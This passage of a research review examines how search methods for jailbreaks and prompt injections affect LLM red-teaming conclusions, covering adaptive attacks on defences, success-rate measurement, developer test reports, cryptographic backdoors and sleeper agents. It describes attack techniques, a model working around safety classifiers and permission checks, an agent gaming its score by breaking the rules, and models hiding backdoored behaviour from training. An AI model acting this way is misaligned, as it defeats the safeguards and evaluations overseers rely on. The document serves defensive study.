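| Vicuna-7B | 90.0 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 89.5 | 47.5 |
| Orca-2-7B | 56.0 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 97.5 | 51.9 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 76.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 |

On Llama-2, the gradient attack did far better than TAP. It broke requests that TAP did not, and these made up at least 29% of all requests. A tester who used only readable prompts would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

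The result was reversed on R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG, using a pool of suffixes that GCG kept updating during training. Afterwards GCG could no longer reach a low loss and succeeded on none of the standard requests, while TAP succeeded on 76.5%. The image and text classifiers trained against one gradient attack had the same weakness. The experiment doesn't show whether R2D2 had no working suffixes left or GCG could no longer find them.

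To save money, the group used Mixtral, an open model, in place of the commercial models that some attacks normally use. This may have weakened PAIR and TAP. The group couldn't run GCG directly on closed models, so it tried suffixes found on open models. These succeeded on 14.0% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 43.7% for TAP.

Fixed templates are a poor measure of what people can do when they adapt to a model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started over, and a third sometimes tried if a reviewer rejected the result. The table compares the red-teamers' success rate with those of six automated attacks on 240 HarmBench requests. All three defences are versions of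 Llama-3-8B, and RR is a form of circuit breaker.

| Defence | GCG | Best other automated attack | All six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2.9 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 2.9 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 34.2 | 68.3 | 87.9 |

Together, the six automated attacks broke almost twice as many requests on DERTA as the best one alone, so different attacks clearly broke different requests. Two of the six used gradients, GCG and an older attack called AutoPrompt, which broke 23.8% of requests. Even with no overlap, those two could have broken only 58.8%, so the attacks without gradients broke at least 9.5% that both missed. People broke at least 19.6% that all six attacks missed.

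The people may have done better partly because they could hold a conversation. About 92% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one message, while every automated attack used only one. The study didn't test people who were limited to a single message, so it can't show how much of their success came from skill and how much from being allowed more messages. The human attacks also cost far more than the automated ones, which ran with default settings. On the other hand, the study judged the human jailbreaks more strictly, with a second person and then a language model checking each one.

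The red-teamers also adapted to each defence. RR often produced gibberish once certain words appeared, so they avoided those words. When a trick that worked well on one model hardly worked on another, they replaced it. GCG cannot adapt this way because it searches for the same kind of suffix every time.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

By 2025, developers commonly tested language-model defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a standard attack with little compute. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose what they thought would work best from gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

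Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted data so the model can tell it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that data, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that flag suspicious text.

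The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and flags the data if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs an assistant a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions.

Reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers and in every StruQ case the group tried. GCG had succeeded on only half of the requests to a model with circuit breakers, even with the improved loss of Geisler and colleagues. The GCG experiment used a different budget, but the gap suggests how much a tester could miss by changing only a suffix. Reinforcement learning also got past Data Sentinel every time, by redefining the model's task rather than telling the model to abandon it.

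The group ran the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a test in which an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar, and the attacker plants instructions in the data the assistant reads. The group allowed the search up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases. The table compares the percentage success rates of the search and one fixed attack template on two of the models the group tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
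|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

(For Protect AI, the group left out some cases in which the attack could not succeed.)

The fixed template never broke GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search broke it in 75% of cases. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks against the model, but the search reached 96%.

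The success rates above 90% depend partly on which model is being defended. On GPT-5 Mini, the search did not succeed that often against any defence, and Spotlighting and PIGuard lowered its success rate to about half. The group expects that several runs per case would raise these figures. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Many successful texts looked like routine office instructions. They presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. A filter can't easily block such text without also blocking real instructions, whereas a suffix of random-looking tokens is much easier to spot.

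An attacker model can also use a written description of the defence. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker model knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when it knew how the defence worked. In the second case, the attacker model soon wrote instructions that applied only during the assistant's normal run. A gradient attack could use the same information only if someone first expressed it as a loss function.

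However, the group ran GCG on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, so these results don't show that gradient search would have failed on the others. Against RPO, GCG succeeded on 96% of requests and reinforcement learning on 98%. If both attacks were tested on the same requests, both must have succeeded on at least 94% of them. So on a weak defence, a suffix search and a search for readable text can find different prompts that work for nearly all the same requests.

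### People and automated search on the same cases

More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' red-teaming competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The group could compare the participants with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The participants together broke all 29, including about nine that the search missed (it succeeded on 69%). The comparison did not include a gradient attack.

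The search ran once on each combination, while up to several hundred people could try each one, and a single success by any of them was enough. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

More runs might have closed much of the gap. By the restart formula, if the search had the same 69% chance on every combination, at least one of three independent runs would succeed on about 97% of them. If the nine it missed were much harder than the rest, extra runs would help less. The group reports that results varied a lot from run to run, so at least some of the misses were probably bad luck. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several short runs would probably have helped more than one long one.

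Individual human attempts rarely worked, despite the 100% figure. In the MELON challenge, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model.

### Results from 2026

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks on six older models, using 100 harmful requests. With up to 15 attempts per request, GCG suffixes found on another model succeeded on 15% of requests to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the plain request up to 15 times succeeded on 7% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude, so the suffixes did no better on Claude than the request alone.

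The best template, which disguises the request as a different kind of task, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to the other model. It was tried up to 36 times per request, but sending the plain request 36 times succeeded on only 8% and 6%, so the extra attempts explain little of the difference. For at least 83 of the 100 requests to GPT-4o, the template succeeded and the GCG suffixes failed. This is weaker evidence against gradient-based search than it seems, because GCG did not have access to the gradients of the models under attack.

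*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make an AI agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. They succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

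Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but they still broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

The 35% rate that Dziemian and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.5 is only a lower bound on the worst case. They call their rates an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents to a single planted message, because participants could see the whole conversation and real attackers usually can't. That may be true of how often real attacks succeed.

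The researchers also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A family of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant covered 21 scenarios and nine models. These attacks presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own controls. A single idea of this kind can reveal failures that many separate suffix searches would miss.

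The competition didn't include a gradient attack, so it can't show whether one would have broken the same scenarios. Outside testers who want to try one can't compute gradients on a closed model, so they have to search on an open one. The transfer results suggest that attacks that work on a weaker open model may rarely work on a more robust closed one.

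## Which red-teaming conclusions depend on the search method

Developers and outside testers use red-teaming results to support five kinds of claim: that a model has a failure, that it has none, that it fails at a certain rate, that it is safer than another model, or that a defence has reduced the risk. A better search can change or reverse the last four, but it can't overturn a confirmed failure.

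### Finding a failure and finding none

If a tester finds one input in the allowed set that makes the model fail, the failure is real whether the input came from a gradient-based search, a random one or a guess.

People can disagree about whether a model's output counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic, its developer, denied it was a real jailbreak. More searching wouldn't settle that dispute, because they disagree about what "jailbreak" means.

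An unsuccessful search shows only that one attack with one budget found nothing, and nobody can yet provide a certificate or an exhaustive check covering every prompt a large chatbot might receive. Developers sometimes limit their claims to what their tests found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, says the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak".

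### Rates depend on settings, attempts and judges

An attack success rate accurately describes one experiment, but it can be far lower than the share of requests for which some attack would work. People often read it as an estimate of that share.

One reason is that most attacks have settings, and papers usually report results for only a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests with many different settings. They then calculated what they call union coverage:

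union coverage = requests broken by at least one setting / all requests tested

This is the rule that AutoAttack uses for images, applied to different versions of a single attack. In PAIR, an attacker language model rewrites the request for the target model. Its settings combine three sets of instructions for the attacker with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The other attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target model a letter-substitution code, then sends the request in that code. Its 36 settings vary the number of examples and the number of letters the code changes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

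| Attack and model | Settings | Average setting | Best setting | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7 | 69 | 88 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6 | 75 | 93 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9 | 81 | 100 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1 | 52 | 85 |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7 | 17 | 43 |

A tester who reported only the best setting of bijection learning would have put Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate at 17%, when at least 43% of the requests had a failure. With an average setting, the tester would have reported less than 3%.

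Maple and colleagues argue that reporting only the best setting understates the threat, because an attacker can try several. They are responding to the objection that the best setting is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They also propose measuring how atypical the best setting is with (best − average) / best. This is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral, where the best setting did five times as well as the average one. The measure helps readers compare attacks, but union coverage is more relevant to the worst case.

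The paper concludes that different settings break different requests, but its data for PAIR fit a simpler explanation about as well, which is that more attempts break more requests. With one round of rewriting on Mistral, the three sets of instructions broke 19%, 17% and 24% of requests separately, and 48% together. If each had succeeded on requests independently, the expected total would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%. Three runs with the same instructions might therefore have done nearly as well. The experiment ran each setting only once, so it can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of extra attempts.

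In the bijection learning results, the best setting on all three models used a "code" that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was in plain text. On Mistral, the six settings of this kind succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests, and the 30 settings that changed at least some letters added only five more. Without a test that sends the plain request the same number of times, nobody can tell how many of these failures the attack caused.

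*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of replies each attack is allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In tests with 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction, got one reply per request and succeeded on 32%. An attack that repeatedly rephrases the request got up to 25 replies and succeeded on 64%. When each attack was allowed at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rephrasing on 16%. The new limit also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

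The choice of judge had an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Averaged over three models, these attacks succeeded on 96.0% of requests when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. This change moved them from first to last among the eight attacks. Of 50 replies from Vicuna that the group examined, 31 just translated the request back into English.

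*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 330 replies, of which human labellers counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The reported accuracy figures imply that one published judging method counted about 305 as successful and another counted none. A tester could therefore have reported a success rate of 92%, 22% or zero for the same replies, depending on the judge.

Attack success rates also depend on the model's environment. In a restricted coding environment, no prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts. The cases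 must therefore differ widely in difficulty, which makes the single-attempt rate a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker can do.

### Comparisons between models

Let w be the share of requests for which a model has a failure, and d the share of those failures that the attack finds. The measured success rate is then

m = w × d

Suppose an attack succeeds less often on model A than on model B. Model A may have fewer failures (a smaller w), or its failures may be harder for this attack to find (a smaller d). Ranking the models by success rate is reliable only if d is similar for both, and a tester can't determine d from the success rates.

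Changing the search method reversed some rankings of image classifiers on rotated pictures. A similar reversal appears in Maple and colleagues' results for language models. Mistral-7B looks safer than Qwen3-0.6B under PAIR (88% union coverage against 93%) but less safe under bijection learning (100% against 85%).

Rankings don't always change. Nguyen and colleagues used three judging methods, and all three ranked Llama-2 first for average robustness over the eight attacks, followed by Qwen3-8B and Vicuna. A large gap that appears under several quite different attacks is good evidence that one model is safer. Proving it requires an upper limit on the safer model's failure rate and a lower limit on the other's. If a certificate shows that model A fails on at most 30% of examples, and an attack has already broken model B on 40%, no later search can reverse the order.

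### A defence that hinders only the attack

The same formula shows how a useless defence can look better than a good one. Suppose a model can be made to fail on 90 of 100 requests. A gradient attack finds two thirds of these failures, so it succeeds on 60 requests. One defence masks the gradient but removes no failures, while another removes two thirds of the failures and does not affect the gradient. The last column shows the results of a black-box search that finds five sixths of the failures in every case.

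| Version of the model | Requests with a failure | Found by gradient attack | Found by black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Masks the gradient | 90 | 6 | 75 |
| Removes failures | 30 | 20 | 25 |

A tester who used only the gradient attack would report that masking cut the success rate by 90% and the other defence cut it by 67%. The tester would then choose masking, which does nothing to protect the model. The black-box search reveals this mistake only because masking doesn't affect that search. Another defence might hinder the black-box search but not the gradient attack.

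An attack needs to be retuned after a defence is added, because the defence can change both w and d. Using the same attack before and after is therefore not a fair comparison, even though only the defence changes. Nasr and colleagues retuned their attacks for the twelve defences they re-tested, and most of the reported reductions in risk disappeared.

### What better tuning of gradient attacks achieved

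Gradient attacks also miss failures because people have designed or tuned them poorly. *Claudini* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the attack programs. The agent started with code for 33 published attacks and their results. It then repeatedly wrote a new version, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and studied the outcome. Its programs used the target model's gradients to search for jailbreaks, and the agent wrote no jailbreaks itself.

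The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks whether messages comply with a safety policy. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful request to make the model skip its reasoning and label the request safe. The agent developed its methods on one request. The group then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with the same compute limit for every attack. The table compares three published attacks with the best method from each of two separate agent runs.

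| Attack | Loss on the development request | Loss on new requests | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30 |
| MAC, which smooths GCG's gradients over time | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40 |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48 |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75 |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80 |

The best published attack broke 19 of the 40 requests, and the agent's best method broke 32. The published attacks reached the lowest loss on the development request but did worse on the new requests, so a tester who compared attacks only on the development request would have picked the weakest attack.

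In a second experiment, agents developed attack methods on a task unrelated to safety, which was to find a 15-token prompt that made a small open model produce ten random tokens. The group then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to ignore instructions in its data. The best published attack succeeded on 82% of 50 cases, even after Optuna, a standard tuning program, had adjusted its settings. The best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, another AI model, succeeded on all 50. Neither agent had practised on Meta-SecAlign or prompt injection.

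Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. On the random-token task, tuning the strongest published attack with Optuna lowered its loss from 4.02 to 2.45 on new targets for one model, while Opus's best method reached 0.26. That method combined earlier attacks, and Opus tried 46 variants of it that differed only in their settings. Opus's best loss in practice was 0.12 when it started with the full collection of attacks, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG.

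The agents had few new ideas, and most of these were ways to escape local optima. One version, for example, replaced some tokens at random when the search stopped improving. So gradient attacks had missed some failures because of their tuning and how they handled a rugged loss, and a search could find those failures while still using gradients. Some of the 33 published attacks don't use gradients, but the strongest one in each experiment did.

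The random-token task could also be solved without search. The prompt could be longer than the target, so it could contain the target itself, for example with an instruction to repeat it. Of the four AI models the group tried as agents, only GPT-5.5 found this solution, and it did so within eight attempts. It started the search from a prompt that already contained the target and reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any method.

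The group told GPT-5.5 not to use this shortcut and left it out of the main comparison, because the aim was to find better search programs. The shortcut version also did worse than the tuned published attacks on Meta-SecAlign. But copying the target is a valid answer to the question of whether any prompt makes the model produce it, and dozens of attack programs had searched for such prompts with far less success than the shortcut did.

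The agents sometimes improved their scores without improving the attack. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to use suffixes longer than the rules allowed, try many random starting points, and start from the best suffix of the previous run. This lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on new ones. A group that lets agents design its attacks therefore needs test cases that the agents can't see.

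*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should withstand attacks designed this way before anyone accepts that it is robust. This test would catch many weak defences, but a defence that passed could still be vulnerable to attacks that use a story or a long conversation, because these agents only improved the search for short suffixes that make a model give a fixed reply.

### What AI developers reported in 2026

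Developers now use several kinds of search on the same model, and the results differ widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes tests of the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks most or all cyberattack tasks at once.

| Search | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed partner, with 30 public jailbreaks | Single requests | No harmful replies |
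| UK AI Security Institute, by hand and with automated methods | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions |
| The same institute | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
| Public competition | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private competition | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
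| Automated attacker based on Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on the Firefox browser, plus some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | No jailbreak |

(The public competition and some of the outside testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards.)

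A developer who had tried only the 30 public jailbreaks would have reported a failure rate of zero for single requests, but the UK institute found a jailbreak for such requests within hours. The competition's small number of successes is also hard to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledges, participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked. The automated attacker could go back and try again. Anthropic's account of the cyber tests mentions no gradient attack, although the company has the access needed to run one.

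Anthropic concludes that breaking these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. One more jailbreak wouldn't refute this claim about effort, but a quick and reliable method would. Its evidence that Fable 5 is safer than earlier models is fairly strong, because the automated attacker worked on those models, completing 73% of tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic had also trained the new safeguards on attacks from its automated red-teamers. The 5% on Fable 5 may partly reflect training against similar attacks, as with the model that was trained against GCG and still failed under TAP.

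Independent testers also attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that month. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes four kinds of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful goals. A panel of three judge models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concludes that overall averages understate the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by competing against defending models. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. A developer who relied only on the human red-teamers would have missed failures in at least 71% of the scenarios. In the earlier comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people found more than the automated search did, so neither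 is always better. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or hours each side had.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This shows that the model learned to resist GPT-Red, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would resist a different attacker. The figure is also an average over attempts, so it doesn't show how the failures are distributed across scenarios. With 1,000 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, a rate of 0.05% would mean 50 successful attacks, which could all come from one scenario or be spread across 50.

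OpenAI claims that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this claim on offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%.

Comparing two models on known jailbreaks can favour the newer model if testers collected the jailbreaks by attacking the older one. Suppose each model fails on 200 of the same 1,000 prompts, and their failures are independent. If testers collect the 200 prompts that broke the older model, the newer one fails on only about 40 of them. The newer model looks five times as safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. If testers had instead collected the prompts that broke the newer model, the older one would look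 safer. Testers can avoid this problem by running new attacks on both models with equal effort.

Google also combines automated and human searches. Google DeepMind (2025) describes manual searching as slow and inefficient, which is one reason it built an automated system to attack Gemini continually. For the Gemini features in its office software, Google also uses human red-teamers and internal and external programmes to discover new attacks. No single search has to be complete for that purpose, because each new attack is a confirmed failure that the company can try to fix.

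### Whether real attackers have the same limits

Criminals, like red-teamers, have limited time and skill. If experts can't find a failure in 1,000 hours, someone searching for an afternoon probably won't either, and a developer may do more good by fixing failures that people are likely to find. On this view, the effort an attack requires matters more than whether a failure exists, and a defence that only makes failures harder to find still reduces the risk.

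This is a good reason to match the search to the attacker. Most attackers can't compute gradients on a closed model, so a failure that only a gradient-based search would find is less urgent there than in a model anyone can download. It is also a good reason to report how much effort the search took, as Anthropic does.

But the argument assumes that attackers search the same way the tester does. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people found jailbreaks for many requests where GCG failed, and a masked gradient does not hinder an attacker who writes persuasive stories. There may also be far more attackers than testers. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a jailbreak, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can publish it for others to use.

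Attackers also improve, so the same model can become easier to break. The success rate against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B rose from 48% to 80% after the agents rewrote the attacks. When somebody publishes a new attack, a developer can update the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic says it plans to make such updates quickly.

Some failures can appear without any attack if the model is sampled enough times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama-2-7B. None succeeded with one reply per request, but when they sampled 100 replies per request, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models, a language-model judge rated at least one reply harmful for 50% of the requests. GCG had succeeded on 18% of the same requests, with one reply per optimized prompt.

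A judge that checks 100 replies per request has 100 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, it would report a failure for 39% of requests to a model that never failed. An informal check by hand estimated that the model really failed on about 42% of requests, so most of the reported failures were probably real. Someone sending these requests would still have to want something harmful, but would not need any skill at jailbreaking.

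Other failures happen to users with ordinary goals. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million. Nobody had searched for an input that would cause them, so the difficulty of such a search gave no protection.

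## Failures that no feasible search would find

Combining gradient, random and human search has often narrowed the gap between the worst failures testers find and the worst a model has. It can't always close that gap, because a model can have failures that no search of practical size would reach.

Suppose a developer builds a model that behaves well unless its input contains a valid digital signature. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the secret key. The model contains only the public key. Whoever holds the secret key can make the model misbehave every time.

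Random search fails because valid signatures are rare. If one string in 2^128 passes the check, a tester who tries a billion strings a second for ten billion years has about one chance in a trillion of finding one. Gradient search fails because the check returns the same result for almost every string, so the loss is flat. A smoother surrogate loss wouldn't help, because any practical method of finding a valid signature from the public key would break the signature scheme. For the same reason, human red-teamers and AI attackers would fail unless they had the secret key.

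### Backdoors protected by cryptography

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model to be set off by a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can add one to any classifier. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as to the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

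The first construction treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. A signature check runs alongside the original classifier and overrides its answer if the signature is valid. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This assumption is standard in cryptography but unproven. If it holds, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Having the complete code doesn't help them find one, although a careful reader might notice the signature check.

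The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of [ sum over i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ]

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer can instead draw the gᵢ with a secret pattern, so that adding a secret vector to x shifts every gᵢ · x by about one half plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly drawn ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. But anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to find the secret vector.

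Every input to a backdoored classifier of this kind is close to an input on which the classifier fails, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust classifier. An efficient method therefore can't certify the robust classifier as robust without also certifying the backdoored one.

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input works if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that its gradient with respect to its weights is zero for every loss, and gradient descent then leaves it unchanged.

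### What the proofs mean for trained models

These proofs show that a dishonest trainer could build such backdoors, not that ordinary training produces them by accident. The second construction also applies only to networks whose first layer stays random, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks get.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) rules out one common way to plant such a failure. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with a chosen reply, and the model learns the rule from them. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Anyone with equally many labelled examples, including a defender, could run the same training and recover any rule that poisoning can install.

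Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fires if the number in one secret position is at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, the backdoor fires if a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models scored about 50% on this rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

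The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a red team lacks. Kaneko therefore ran a test in which the defender had only the backdoored model and used a program called PICCOLO to propose likely triggers. The backdoor fired only if the prompt contained all of k chosen strings. For k up to 2, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For k from 3 to 8 it needed roughly three times as many, and for k = 10 most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The test also gave PICCOLO the reply the backdoor would produce, which a real tester usually wouldn't know.

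The result doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights. It also doesn't cover systems that call an outside program, so an AI agent that can run code might still be able to check a signature.

### Sleeper agents

A search can miss a trigger even when no cryptography is involved. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to be helpful during evaluation but behave harmfully in certain contexts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that one such trigger was the current year in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

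Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that a search had found to cause bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could survive all of this training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour better hidden.

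The likely reason is that adversarial training corrects only the failures the search finds. If none of the prompts it finds contains the trigger, the model can fit the new training examples by misbehaving only on the exact trigger. Later tests find fewer failures, although the trigger works as well as before.

A year is much easier to guess than a digital signature, though. A tester who suspected that the date mattered could try every year of a century with 100 prompts, but it is hard to know that the date is the thing to vary.

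### Recovering triggers

Some recent methods use the model itself to narrow the search. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, that tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner looks for strings that recur in these examples and ranks the strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

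The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to activate on inputs that only resemble the trigger.

Models seem to vary in how precisely a prompt must match the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A search has many more working triggers to find in such a model than in one that needs a valid signature.

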